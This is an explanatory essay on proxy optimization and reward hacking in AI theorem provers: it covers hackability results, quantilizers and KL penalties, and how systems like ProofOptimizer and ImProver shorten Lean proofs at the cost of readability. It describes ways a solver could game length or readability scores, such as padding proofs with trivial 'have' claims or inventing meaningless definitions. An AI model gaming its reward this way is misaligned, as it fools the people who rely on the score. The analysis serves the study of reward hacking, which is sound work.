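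The condition is so strict because a measure can rank every individual proof correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three proofs have true readability 0, 6 and 10, and a measure scores them 0, 2 and 10, which is the right order. One solver always writes the middle proof, and another writes the worst or the best with equal probability. Their true averages are 6 and 5, so the first solver is better. Their measured averages are 2 and 5, so the second scores higher.

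The theorem still applies when the solver is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because such sets contain a continuous range of policies. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. For any such list, Skalse and colleagues prove that some stand-in exists that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small oversight in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line.

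Although unhackable stand-ins exist, length is not necessarily one of them. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one is not, because the robot would then prefer cleaning that room to cleaning both of the others. Roughly, a stand-in can omit details only if together they matter less than any single detail it includes.

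Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict, since training may never reach the offending pair of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for a stand-in that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The stand-in is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Applying this definition to proofs means checking whether the solver's output is harder to read after training than before, which is what people need to know.

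An approximate guarantee is also possible, but its condition is demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if a measure is never wrong by more than ε on any available option, then the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the measure can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A small error on tested examples gives no such bound. Length may track readability closely in every proof that people have written and still be a very poor measure of the 7-line proof's readability.

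In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which several valuable features compete for limited resources and the proxy rewards only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives the unrewarded features to their lowest possible values, because any resources they use could have gone to a rewarded feature. Comments, descriptive names and worked examples all add symbols, and a reward for brevity gives no credit for them. The outcome is worse than the starting point if, for example, removing all the comments from a proof always makes it less readable, whatever else improves. Neth's result describes the end of the process and does not predict how soon quality starts to fall.

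### Optimizing less

One way to avoid these effects is to stop optimizing before they occur. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid extremal effects, but that optimizing too hard leads to atypical outputs.

The simplest way to limit optimization is to compare only a few candidates. Choosing the best of n makes any particular output at most n times as likely as before. If a trick appears in one ordinary proof in a million, the best of a hundred has at most a one in ten thousand chance of containing it. But this limit also reduces expected readability, which is 1.8 with 100 candidates instead of 2.7 in the table above.

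Early stopping ends training while quality is still rising. By itself it does not guarantee good quality, because the score does not show when quality peaks. Developers would need readers to test proofs at intervals, which means collecting the judgments that the measure was supposed to replace.

A common alternative is to penalize KL divergence during training. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues found that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by very rarely producing an extremely high-scoring output. KL divergence limits the overall shift in probabilities, so a single output can still become much more likely. For example, raising the frequency of a trick from one proof in a million to one in a hundred produces a divergence of about 0.08,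 less than half the divergence produced by choosing the better of two ordinary proofs.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to systems that maximize a score. The quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the proofs that competent people would write. It ranks the possible outputs by score and picks at random from a top fraction q, say the best 1%. Every output in that top 1% becomes a hundred times as likely as before, and everything else becomes impossible. So if the average harm of some kind is c under the base distribution, it is at most c/q after selection, or 100c in this example.

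In the worked example, choosing at random from the top 1% gives an expected readability of about 1.9. In the version where one proof in a thousand uses a trick, all the tricks fall within the top 1% and make up a tenth of it. The quantilizer picks a trick one time in ten, while the best of 10,000 is almost always a trick. With q at 0.1%, the quantilizer would almost always pick a trick too. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method works best when some fairly common outputs are clearly better than imitating the base distribution. Otherwise, plain imitation is better.

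The guarantee depends on how often the base distribution produces unreadable proofs. When q is 1%, at most one base proof in 2,000 can be unreadable if the bound is to ensure that at most 5% of selected proofs are. If a fifth of base proofs are unreadable, the bound allows every selected proof to be unreadable.

Mathlib could supply such a base for textbook theorems, but people write almost no correct proofs of open problems. If only one attempt in a million is correct, discarding the failures makes each remaining proof a million times as likely, even before any selection for length. Any unreadable method that makes success easier will be common among the remaining proofs. The only practical base is then the solver's own correct proofs, and people would have to establish that most of them are readable before the limit could protect them.

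## Brevity: dense notation and one-line automation

Lean has tactics that replace pages of argument with a single line, and AI systems already use them to shorten proofs. Lean still checks the shortened proof, so it is as certain as the original. Whether a person can read it depends on what the AI system removed, which depends partly on how the system measures length.

### Counting length

A program can count a Lean proof's lines, characters, tokens or tactics, but each count ignores something that matters to a reader.

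Line count is the easiest measure of length to reduce, because Lean allows several tactics on one line. The symbol `<;>` joins two tactics so that the second runs on every goal the first leaves unproved, and a long chain of tactics joined this way still counts as one line.

A character count does charge for crowded lines, but it also charges for comments and descriptive names, so it rewards renaming `double_even` to `d`.

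Measuring length in a language model's tokens also penalizes comments and long names. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a tokenizer written for Lean, which discards comments and the theorem's statement, then counts each name, number or symbol as one token. `IsEven` therefore counts the same as `E`. But names can include full stops and digits, so dense notation can still lower the count. One machine proof of a 1983 Olympiad problem contains the expression `h₀.2.1.le`. Here `h₀` combines the facts that a, b and c are positive, `.2.1` picks out the fact about b, and `.le` weakens it from "greater than 0" to "at least 0". The whole expression counts as one token, as does the name of any library theorem, however long that theorem's proof is.

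*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) counts tactic calls instead, which ignores the arguments passed to each tactic. The same 1983 proof calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of inequalities, with a list of 18 hints. The call counts as one tactic, however many hints it includes.

### One fact with two proofs

The square of a natural number below 100 leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. The first proof below checks every case. The second uses parity and doesn't need the bound of 100.

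```lean
theorem sq_below_100 (n : Nat) (h : n < 100) :
    n * n % 4 = 0 ∨ n * n % 4 = 1 := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num

theorem sq_all (n : Nat) :
    n * n % 4 = 0 ∨ n * n % 4 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, even | odd⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd' n
  · have h : n * n = 4 * (k * k) := by rw [even]; ring
    omega
  · have h : n * n = 4 * (k * k + k) + 1 := by rw [odd]; ring
    omega
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder and `∨` means "or". In the first proof, `interval_cases n` replaces n with each integer from 0 to 99, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic in each of the 100 cases.

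The second proof first cites a Mathlib theorem that every n is either 2k or 2k + 1 for some k. If n = 2k, its square is 4k², which leaves remainder 0. If n = 2k + 1, its square is 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Each `have` line states one of these formulas, `ring` checks the algebra, and `omega` works out the remainder.

| Measure, without the theorem's statement | Case check | Parity proof |
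|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 | 5 |
| Characters, without indentation | 29 | 165 |
| Lean tokens | 4 | 63 |
| Tactics | 2 | 9 |

The case check scores better on every measure, but only the parity proof explains why the fact is true. A reader can restate its reason in a sentence and reuse it. For example, the formula for odd squares, (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, also shows that they leave remainder 1 on division by 8, because k² + k = k(k + 1) is always even.

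The case check uses nothing specific to squares, so the same line also proves that the cube of a number below 100 leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9. The check covers only numbers up to 99. With a limit of a million, Lean would have to check a million cases, and no finite number of cases covers all natural numbers.

Checking cases can be readable, however. The squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave remainders 0, 1, 0 and 1 on division by 4, and these four cases cover every number because the remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n. Macbeth's proof that tries 45 values of y is readable for the same reason, since she first shows why no other values are possible. The 100-case check has no such explanation, and none of the four counts measures whether a proof has one.

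### How ProofOptimizer shortens proofs

Gu and colleagues set out to tidy the long proofs that other AI systems write. One of these, Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the corresponding informal proof. Like Macbeth, Gu and colleagues blame training that rewards only correctness.

They trained an open language model with 7 billion parameters on Lean, collected 145,000 theorems with machine-written proofs for it to shorten, and then trained it further in two ways.

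In expert iteration, the model writes four shorter versions of each proof and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model then trains on the shortest valid version if it is at least 20% shorter than the proof it started from. The next round starts from the shortened proofs.

In reinforcement learning, if the model turns a proof of |x| tokens into a valid proof of |y| ≤ |x| tokens, it receives a reward of (|x| − |y|)/|x|, the fraction of tokens removed. Otherwise, the reward is 0. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75. The training had no penalty on KL divergence, so nothing in the reward kept the model close to its original way of writing.

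Reinforcement learning made single attempts better but less varied. On miniF2F, one attempt by the version trained with reinforcement learning shortened proofs by 64% on average, compared with 49% for the version trained only by expert iteration. With the best of 32 attempts, the reductions were 71% and 72%. Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration version for their strongest results.

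To get those results, they had the model write 64 shorter versions of a proof, kept the shortest valid one and gave it back to the model. After six such rounds, they ran two more with 1,024 versions each, for a total of up to 2,432 candidates per proof. The original proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2, another AI prover, and covered miniF2F and PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition. The table gives the average number of Lean tokens.

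| Stage | miniF2F (194 proofs) | PutnamBench (75 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 334 | 1,468 |
| After a program removed tactics that do nothing | 302 | 1,359 |
| After eight rounds of selection for length | 75 | 811 |
| After eight rounds of selection for low computation instead | 96 | 904 |

Selecting for shorter proofs cut the average length by 88% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench. Long proofs were harder to shorten because the model struggled to keep them correct. Gu and colleagues also shortened four Olympiad proofs by Seed-Prover by between 44% and 54%, using up to 4,096 candidates per round and about 3,000 GPU hours per problem. They kept every lemma statement but excluded them from the token count, so a needlessly complicated statement did not increase the measured length.

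The 2025 preprint measures the proofs' length, running time and usefulness as training data, but reports no test with human readers. A model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals. This suggests that the shortened proofs are easier for a model to learn from, but it is weak evidence about how easily people can read them. The proofs that Gu and colleagues print are more informative about readability.

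### What the shortened proofs leave out

Some of the deleted text was unnecessary. For the 1983 Olympiad inequality, ProofOptimizer cut the hints from 18 to six, so a reader can see which facts matter. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that prunes redundant tactics from its own proofs, partly to make them easier for people to read. In a representative run, it simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It restarts the search after each deletion because some tactics become removable only when others are gone. I don't see how a reader would lose anything from this kind of shortening.

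But removing tactics that do nothing shortened the proofs in the table by only 9% and 7% on average. The program that removes them misses some kinds of waste, such as a detour that changes the goal and then changes it back. Still, most of the reduction came from rewriting the argument, and there are several ways to do that even without new definitions.

**Handing the argument to a powerful tactic.** In a problem from the 1984 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each term of a sequence is one more than the term before, and the first 98 terms add up to 137. The task is to show that the even-numbered terms of these 98 add up to 93. Each even-numbered term is one more than its predecessor, so the sum of the 49 even-numbered terms exceeds the sum of the 49 odd-numbered ones by 49, and (137 + 49)/2 = 93.

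Goedel-Prover-V2 took a longer route. It wrote every term as a starting value plus its position, solved for the starting value and computed the second sum. ProofOptimizer reduced this to two tactics: `simp_all`, which writes out both sums term by term, and `linarith`, which solves the resulting linear equations. The original proof is tedious, but a patient reader could learn a method from it, which isn't possible with the shortened proof because it leaves the arithmetic to Lean.

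In miniF2F, a significant number of proofs shrank to a single step, typically a call to one such tactic.

**Leaving out intermediate claims.** Another problem gives three linear equations in a, b and c and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof used 214 tokens and established that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7. The shortened proof uses 11 tokens, states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to tactics, so the values of b and c never appear. An expert may well prefer the short version, since solving linear equations is routine and the original buried the three values in clutter. A student checking the answer by hand would want the missing values.

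A solver can shorten a proof by using symbols whose meaning depends on context. ImProver did this to the proof of a human-written lemma from the 2022 Olympiad. The lemma states that if every x has exactly one partner under a symmetric relation, then the partner of x's partner is x. The human proof calls x's partner y and y's partner w, then states and proves the key claim that x = w. ImProver's version has six tactics instead of twelve, and it replaces the claim x = w with the expression `h1u' _ ((h2 _ _).mpr h1e)`, in which the three underscores stand for x, y and x. Lean can infer these values, but a reader has to work them out in their head, along with what the expression proves.

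The shortened proofs that Gu and colleagues print have no comments, although some of the original proofs use them to explain steps, for example that the next line will check each possible value. Their token count gives the model no reward for either deleting or keeping comments, and the model writes each proof afresh.

### Short proofs that run slowly

Shortening usually made proofs faster to check. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 became more than 10% faster, as did 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs. But some became much slower, usually because a short brute-force search had replaced a longer, faster method. The proof about the sum of even-numbered terms took 10.8 seconds to check, up from 0.9.

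In a worse case, the theorem was that two numbers m and n with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. The original proof assumes the opposite, so m and n are both at most 71, and tries each value of m in turn. A quick call to `omega` eliminates 69 of the 71 values before the proof starts trying values of n. The shortened proof omits this five-token call and checks n for every m, so its running time rises from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

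In a follow-up experiment that Macbeth suggested and coded, Gu and colleagues kept the same model and eight rounds but selected the proof that needed the fewest heartbeats, Lean's measure of computation. No miniF2F proof became slower this time, and the number that became more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138. The proofs averaged 96 tokens, compared with 75 when selected for length. Gu and colleagues suggest that optimizing length and heartbeats together could improve both readability and running time.

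Proof length is related to the computation needed to check a proof, but how closely is unclear. Gu and colleagues found that length and heartbeats generally correlate. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, found only a weak correlation between token length and compilation time, because some short tactics trigger a lot of computation. Their system therefore treats the two separately. It labels each of its 9,237 rewriting strategies with the time it typically saves, and the user chooses whether to favour short proofs or ones that compile quickly. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) likewise treats source length, the computation needed for checking, and compatibility with different versions of Lean as separate properties.

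Limiting computation removes the most wasteful brute force, but a fast proof can still be opaque. In one miniF2F theorem, x is a negative integer, 24x leaves remainder 15 on division by 1199, and the goal is to show that x is at most −449. The original proof checked all 448 negative integers above −449 and took 2.5 seconds. ProofOptimizer found a proof that is just a single call to `omega` and takes half a second. Goedel-Prover-V2 had not found this proof in 64 attempts.

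This is shorter and faster, but neither proof shows why the answer is correct. Since 24 × 50 = 1200, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 1199, multiplying by 50 undoes the multiplication by 24. So x must leave remainder 15 × 50 = 750, and the largest negative number that does is 750 − 1199 = −449. A reader could use this argument to solve the problem for other numbers. Rewarding fewer tokens or fewer heartbeats would remove the argument from any proof that included it.

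### ImProver and its measure of readability

ImProver came a year before ProofOptimizer and used no training. It gives the language model GPT-4o the goals remaining after each proof step, relevant passages from Mathlib, human-written examples and Lean's error messages. It cut the number of tactics in a proof by 21% on average, compared with 4% for GPT-4o alone. It shortened only about a third of the proofs, but those shrank by 55%. Gu and colleagues describe this approach as ineffective on the very long proofs that newer provers write.

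In the 2024 version of ImProver, Ahuja and colleagues also measured readability as the number of `have` statements that spell out a claim, divided by the number of tactics. A proof that states its intermediate claims is easier to follow than a bare list of commands, but a solver can raise the score of almost any proof by inserting `have : 1 = 1 := rfl`, which is true but doesn't help the reader.

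The version published in 2025 calls the same score "declarative" and warns that overusing `have` can raise it without contributing to the proof. It also introduces a mixed score that subtracts one point for each tactic and adds five for each `have` statement. A useless claim therefore gains four points, and nothing limits how many a solver can add. Ahuja and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the model human-written examples of each style instead of relying only on the score. That may be enough for GPT-4o with fifteen attempts per proof, but it would be less reassuring for a model trained on the score.

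Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, did train a model on such scores, again with 7 billion parameters. One of their measures, which Macbeth suggested, counts the library theorems that a proof names, since a reader has to know or look up each one. They point out that a proof using `simp` or `omega` may rely on many facts without naming any. One of their printed examples cuts the library names from six to three but adds a call to `tauto`. This tactic searches for a logical argument on its own, so the reader has fewer names to look up but less idea of which facts the proof uses.

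How much the model shortened proofs depended heavily on who had written the originals. It removed an average of 1.28 tactics per theorem in HepLean, a physics library, but only 0.016 in Mathlib, whose proofs are often already concise. Ahuja and colleagues describe all their measures as proxies that no reviewers have validated, and they did not ask library maintainers which proofs they preferred.

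### The same problem in English prose

Schools and publishers had similar trouble with readability formulas for English. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the best known, estimates the American school grade that a text suits:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Readability formulas based on sentence and word length make some sense for ordinary writing, because difficult texts tend to have long sentences and long words. But Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) objected that such formulas ignore how the ideas are organized, how difficult and familiar the content is, and how the page is laid out. They cite research in which formulas failed to predict how well readers understood particular texts.

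Publishers nevertheless had a strong reason to optimize the score. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) report in *Why Readability Formulas Fail* that some American states would consider a series of reading textbooks only if it met a formula's criteria.

Splitting sentences is an easy way to lower the grade. "The ice melted because the sun came out" can become "The sun came out. The ice melted." The average sentence drops from eight words to three and a half, which alone lowers the grade by about 1.8, but the reader has to guess that the sun melted the ice. When editors rewrote texts this way, the results were often harder to follow, because splitting the sentences had removed the connections between ideas. Deleting the claim x = w from a proof makes it harder to follow in much the same way.

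Automatic text simplification has since run into the same problem. Researchers regularly used the Flesch-Kincaid grade to evaluate systems that rewrite sentences in simpler language. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that simple manipulation of a system's output could improve its grade dramatically while barely changing BLEU and SARI, two automatic scores that compare the output with texts people wrote. A researcher who looked at all three scores could easily have mistaken the manipulated system for a better one. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend dropping the combined grade and using its components, along with other statistics, for post-hoc analysis of what a system did.

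## Description length: definitions that compress without explaining

Line and token counts measure a proof's length in a fixed vocabulary. Mathematicians shorten long arguments mainly by adding to the vocabulary, and a solver can do the same. Description length counts new definitions along with the text that uses them, so a solver can't lower its score by moving its argument into an uncounted lemma. It can still lower its score by inventing definitions that it uses often but that mean nothing to a reader.

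### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Take a universal computer U, which is one that can simulate every other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and then stop:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A million zeros have very low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because any program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Aaronson puts this informally in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*: "The overwhelming majority of strings are patternless."

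Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* that changing the computer changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a fixed translation program lets one computer run the other's programs. For a proof of a few hundred symbols, that constant can exceed the length of the proof, so the choice of computer is in effect an assumption about what the reader already knows.

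No program can compute K(x) for every x. Some shorter candidate may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever print x and stop. People therefore work with restricted versions, such as the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It chooses, from a given family of theories, the theory H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H)

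where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the theory, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the theory. This is a two-part code.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, 900 of them heads. Writing out the tosses takes 1,000 bits. Stating that heads come up 90% of the time takes perhaps ten bits, and an efficient code based on that figure then needs about 469 bits for the tosses, for a total of 479. A theory that lists every toss needs no further bits to encode them, but is itself 1,000 bits long. The total is lowest for a theory that states the regularity and leaves out the random details.

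In a proof, the definitions and lemmas are the theory, and the rest of the text, written in terms of them, is the data. Gu and colleagues did not count the tokens in lemma statements, so their total omitted part of the theory's length.

### When a definition saves space

Stating `double_even` once and citing it saves space because the argument recurs, as it does for any repeated passage. A 40-token passage that occurs 12 times takes 480 tokens. If the solver defines it once, with 3 extra tokens for the keyword, the name and the defining sign, and cites it with one token each time, it takes 40 + 3 + 12 = 55 tokens.

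Defining a passage of L tokens that occurs n times saves space when Ln > L + 3 + n. A 40-token passage must occur at least twice for a definition to save space, a three-token passage at least four times, and a two-token passage at least six times. Defining a passage that occurs only once always makes the text longer.

The inequality does not depend on meaning. Suppose a proof shows twelve times that some number is even and then, each time, that another number is positive. The evenness arguments share only their last 20 tokens, and the positivity arguments share only their first 20. The repeated 40-token passage is then the end of one argument joined to the start of another. Defining it saves exactly as much as defining a useful concept of the same length. It even saves more than naming the two halves separately, which would take 2 × (20 + 3 + 12) = 70 tokens. Lean would allow this because,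 although a lemma needs a statement, a macro can name any run of tactics.

Description length also counts each definition once, when the solver writes it, and ignores the effort of learning it. Decimal notation, the basic example of Aksenov and colleagues, needs only five names beyond 1 to write any number below a million in at most 54 symbols. They also consider naming every perfect square. Any whole number then takes at most four symbols because, by Lagrange's theorem, every whole number is a sum of four squares. But the reader needs about a thousand names for the numbers below a million.

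The thousand definitions would lengthen a text that contains one number but would greatly shorten one that contains a hundred thousand. So a solver that minimizes total length over a large library can use a much larger vocabulary than would suit a reader who wants one theorem from it.

### Twenty definitions and a million copies

The savings multiply when definitions use earlier definitions:

```lean
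def d0 (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1
def d1 (n : Nat) : Nat := d0 (d0 n)
def d2 (n : Nat) : Nat := d1 (d1 n)
```

If the pattern continues up to `d20`, each of the 20 definitions after `d0` uses the one before it twice. The file has about 300 tokens, but `d20` unfolds to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies of `d0`.

A reader can understand the file without unfolding it, though, because `d1` adds 2, `d2` adds 4, and `d20` adds 1,048,576. This is no longer true if each definition also does something irregular between its two uses of the previous one, such as squaring the result and keeping the remainder on division by a different prime. The file is only slightly longer, but there may be no summary of `d20` shorter than the file itself. To find the value of `d20` at 7, a reader has to carry out the calculation.

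Readers can't tell a helpful chain of definitions from an opaque one by how much it unfolds, because good human definitions unfold enormously too. The best-known example comes from Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who rebuilt much of mathematics from set theory. Their 1956 volume defines the number 1 in a footnote, in abbreviated form. According to Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, Bourbaki suggested that the full definition would take some tens of thousands of symbols. It actually takes the number in the paper's title, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links between symbols to make it unambiguous. Mathias (1999) calculated in *The ineffable name of 1* that the symbols would fill more than a million books of a thousand pages each.

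The growth comes from the way Bourbaki express "there exists an x such that R", which is to replace every x in the formula R with an expression that contains all of R. If R has L symbols and x occurs k times, the result has L(k + 1) symbols. In one of Mathias's examples, R has 50 symbols, with x occurring twice and y five times. Expanding "there exists a y" first gives 50 × 6 = 300 symbols, in which x occurs 12 times, and then expanding "there exists an x" gives 300 × 13 = 3,900. The other order gives 50 × 3 × 16 = 2,400 symbols, although the two formulas are trivially equivalent.

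Bourbaki's 1970 edition defined ordered pairs in terms of sets instead of taking them as basic. The logician Robert Solovay (1998) used a program to show that this change lengthens the fully unfolded definition of the number 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols, although it does not make the number harder to understand. Mathias defines 1 in Bourbaki's own language with only 176 symbols, so the unfolded length depends on arbitrary choices of definition and basic terms.

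Ordinary entries in Mathlib behave similarly. Aksenov and colleagues mention one that is 7 tokens long as written and about 10⁴⁸ symbols long when unwrapped. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) measured unwrapped length per token in Mathlib and in four large libraries that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. The ratio is about 2⁷³ for Mathlib as a whole and ranges from 2¹⁶ to 2²²⁹ across its subject areas. The AI-written libraries fall within that range, between 2⁷⁴ and 2¹⁶⁶. This ratio is therefore a poor guide to who wrote a library, and it doesn't measure whether people can read it.

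It matters more whether a reader can use a definition without unfolding it. Asher and Pellegrino point out that Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions but, outside a few files, uses them only through general results, such as the rules of arithmetic. A mathematician can work with real numbers for years without thinking about the construction. The irregular version of `d20` has no such general results, or at least none that its author has written down.

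### Why a shortest program looks random

Description length has a more basic problem if the solver minimizes it completely. Let p be a shortest program that prints x, and suppose a program q prints p. The instruction "run q, then run whatever it prints" also prints x. It adds a fixed number of bits, c, to the length of q. No program for x is shorter than p, so

|q| + c ≥ |p|, and therefore |q| ≥ |p| − c.

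A shortest program p for x is itself incompressible, in that no description of p can save more than c bits, where c does not depend on x. Any noticeable pattern in p would allow a shorter program, so p looks much like a series of coin tosses.

People need patterns to read. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter once the statistics of up to 100 letters are taken into account, which makes it roughly 75% redundant. Shannon arrived at such figures by having people guess a passage one letter at a time and telling them the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right on the first try and made most of the mistakes at the start of words and syllables.

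Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash. The passage begins like this:

```text
THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT
----ROO------NOT-V-----I---
```

In principle, the second line contains as much information as the first. But to restore the missing letters, the decoder has to make exactly the same guesses as the original guesser, so Shannon imagined the decoder as the guesser's mathematically identical twin. Similarly, if a solver left out whatever it found predictable, a person with different expectations could not fill the gaps.

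Redundancy also exposes mistakes. A wrong letter in an English sentence usually produces a word that doesn't exist or doesn't fit, and Shannon notes that readers use their knowledge of the language to correct such errors. In an incompressible text, a changed symbol produces another text that looks just as plausible. The error in `IsEven` is easy to notice only because of its name, and a solver that minimizes description length has no reason to keep that name.

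This theorem concerns programs in an unrestricted language, where an author can use any string of bits. A Lean proof has to follow a grammar, repeat keywords and state its theorems, so even the shortest Lean proof of a theorem contains patterns that an ordinary file compressor could remove. Since K(x) is uncomputable, a solver also cannot in general confirm that it has reached the minimum. Aryal's measurements of repeated material showed that existing machine proofs are far from it. The theorem is best read as a warning about where pressure to shorten proofs leads. A solver moves closer to the unrestricted case if it may invent its own notation, macros and tactics, all of which Lean permits.

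### Short texts that take a long time to unfold

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. For any theorem T that has a formal proof, a program can go through all possible texts in order of length, use Lean to check each one, and print the first that proves T. This program consists of the statement of T and a fixed set of instructions, so the proof it prints has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most the length of the statement plus a constant, even if mathematicians spent a century looking for a proof. The program might need longer than the age of the universe to find it, and a reader learns nothing from the program's text.

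Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth adds computation time, which description length leaves out. Roughly, an object is deep if producing it from a nearly shortest description takes a lot of computation. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* calls a long row of zeros shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no much shorter program exists and the fastest way to print the string is to copy it out. The second million digits of π look random but may be deep, because a short program can produce them by calculating π and discarding the first million digits, which takes time. Nobody has proved that no short program can do it quickly.

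Formally, an object x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Suppose a 200-bit program prints x in a trillion steps, and every faster program contains x written out in 5,000 bits. Each faster program is then compressible by about 4,800 bits, so x is a trillion steps deep with about 4,800 bits of significance.

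Depth is not a defect in a proof. Bennett proposed it as a measure of organization, and he counted fossils as deep because a fossil is plausible only as the product of a long history. A written-out proof of a hard theorem may be deep in the same sense, since it records the results of a long search. The problem is short text that the reader has to unfold. Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it starts a long but finite computation and contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. The irregular version of `d20` is ambitious, and so is a one-line proof that makes Lean check a huge number of cases. The reader of such a proof must either repeat the computation or trust the machine, whereas a longer proof could have supplied the intermediate results.

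Depth is no easier to compute than Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that one is shallow is impossible in general. But the running time of a particular proof is easy to measure, and adding a penalty for it to the two-part code would penalize the exhaustive search above very heavily. It would not catch a proof like the single call to `omega`, which took half a second but doesn't show the reader why the result holds.

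### What programs define when they compress proofs

*Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions* (Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, 2010) describes a program that minimizes essentially this two-part code. The program counts the symbols in a proof, looks for the definition that most reduces the combined size of the definition and the rewritten proof, applies it wherever possible, and repeats until no further definition helps. It chooses definitions one at a time because finding the best possible set seems to be very hard.

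They ran it on 7,807 proofs that an automatic prover called E had found for a standard collection of test problems. The program finished 4,890 of them within the limit of 60 seconds per proof. The median proof shrank to 81% of its original size, and 135 proofs shrank to less than half. The best result went from 2,277 symbols to 420. Its first definition, an 86-symbol equation with a deeply nested term on one side, removed nearly half of the original symbols.

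Some of the program's definitions were good. In two proofs from current research in algebra, it first found the right inverse, the operation 1/x, and soon afterwards the left inverse. In three related proofs from another area, it immediately found an expression that specialists already considered important. These successes matter because the program had no information about what mathematicians find interesting.

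Vyskočil and colleagues report that definitions which shorten a proof rarely interest a mathematician, and they call the overall result "a mess". Many definitions saved only one symbol per use but applied almost everywhere. For example, if a theory has a single operation f, most lines of a proof have the form f(x, y) = z or f(x, y) = f(z, u). Their program can define a new symbol P so that P(x, y, z) means f(x, y) = z, which saves one symbol per line and explains nothing. A single definition of this kind, used on about two thirds of the lines, shortened one algebra proof from 726 symbols to 705.

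Vyskočil and colleagues suggest two repairs. One gives the equality sign a weight of zero. The other gives each new symbol a weight one higher than that of the heaviest symbol in its definition, as a penalty for having to learn it. They tested neither, but the effect on these abbreviations is easy to calculate. Each cell below gives a line's weight before and after the program abbreviates it.

| Counting rule | f(x, y) = z | f(x, y) = f(z, u) |
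|---|---|---|
| Every symbol costs 1 | 5 → 4 | 7 → 5 |
| Equality is free | 4 → 4 | 6 → 5 |
| Learning penalty | 5 → 5 | 7 → 6 |
| Both changes | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |

Either repair alone removes the incentive for the three-variable trick but leaves the incentive for the four-variable one. Using both repairs removes both incentives but does little about nesting. The definitions in the chain from `d1` to `d20` come to 120 symbols under the plain count and 770 with the learning penalty, while the unfolded text has about two million. A penalty large enough to rule out that chain would also rule out decimal notation, which saves space in the same way.

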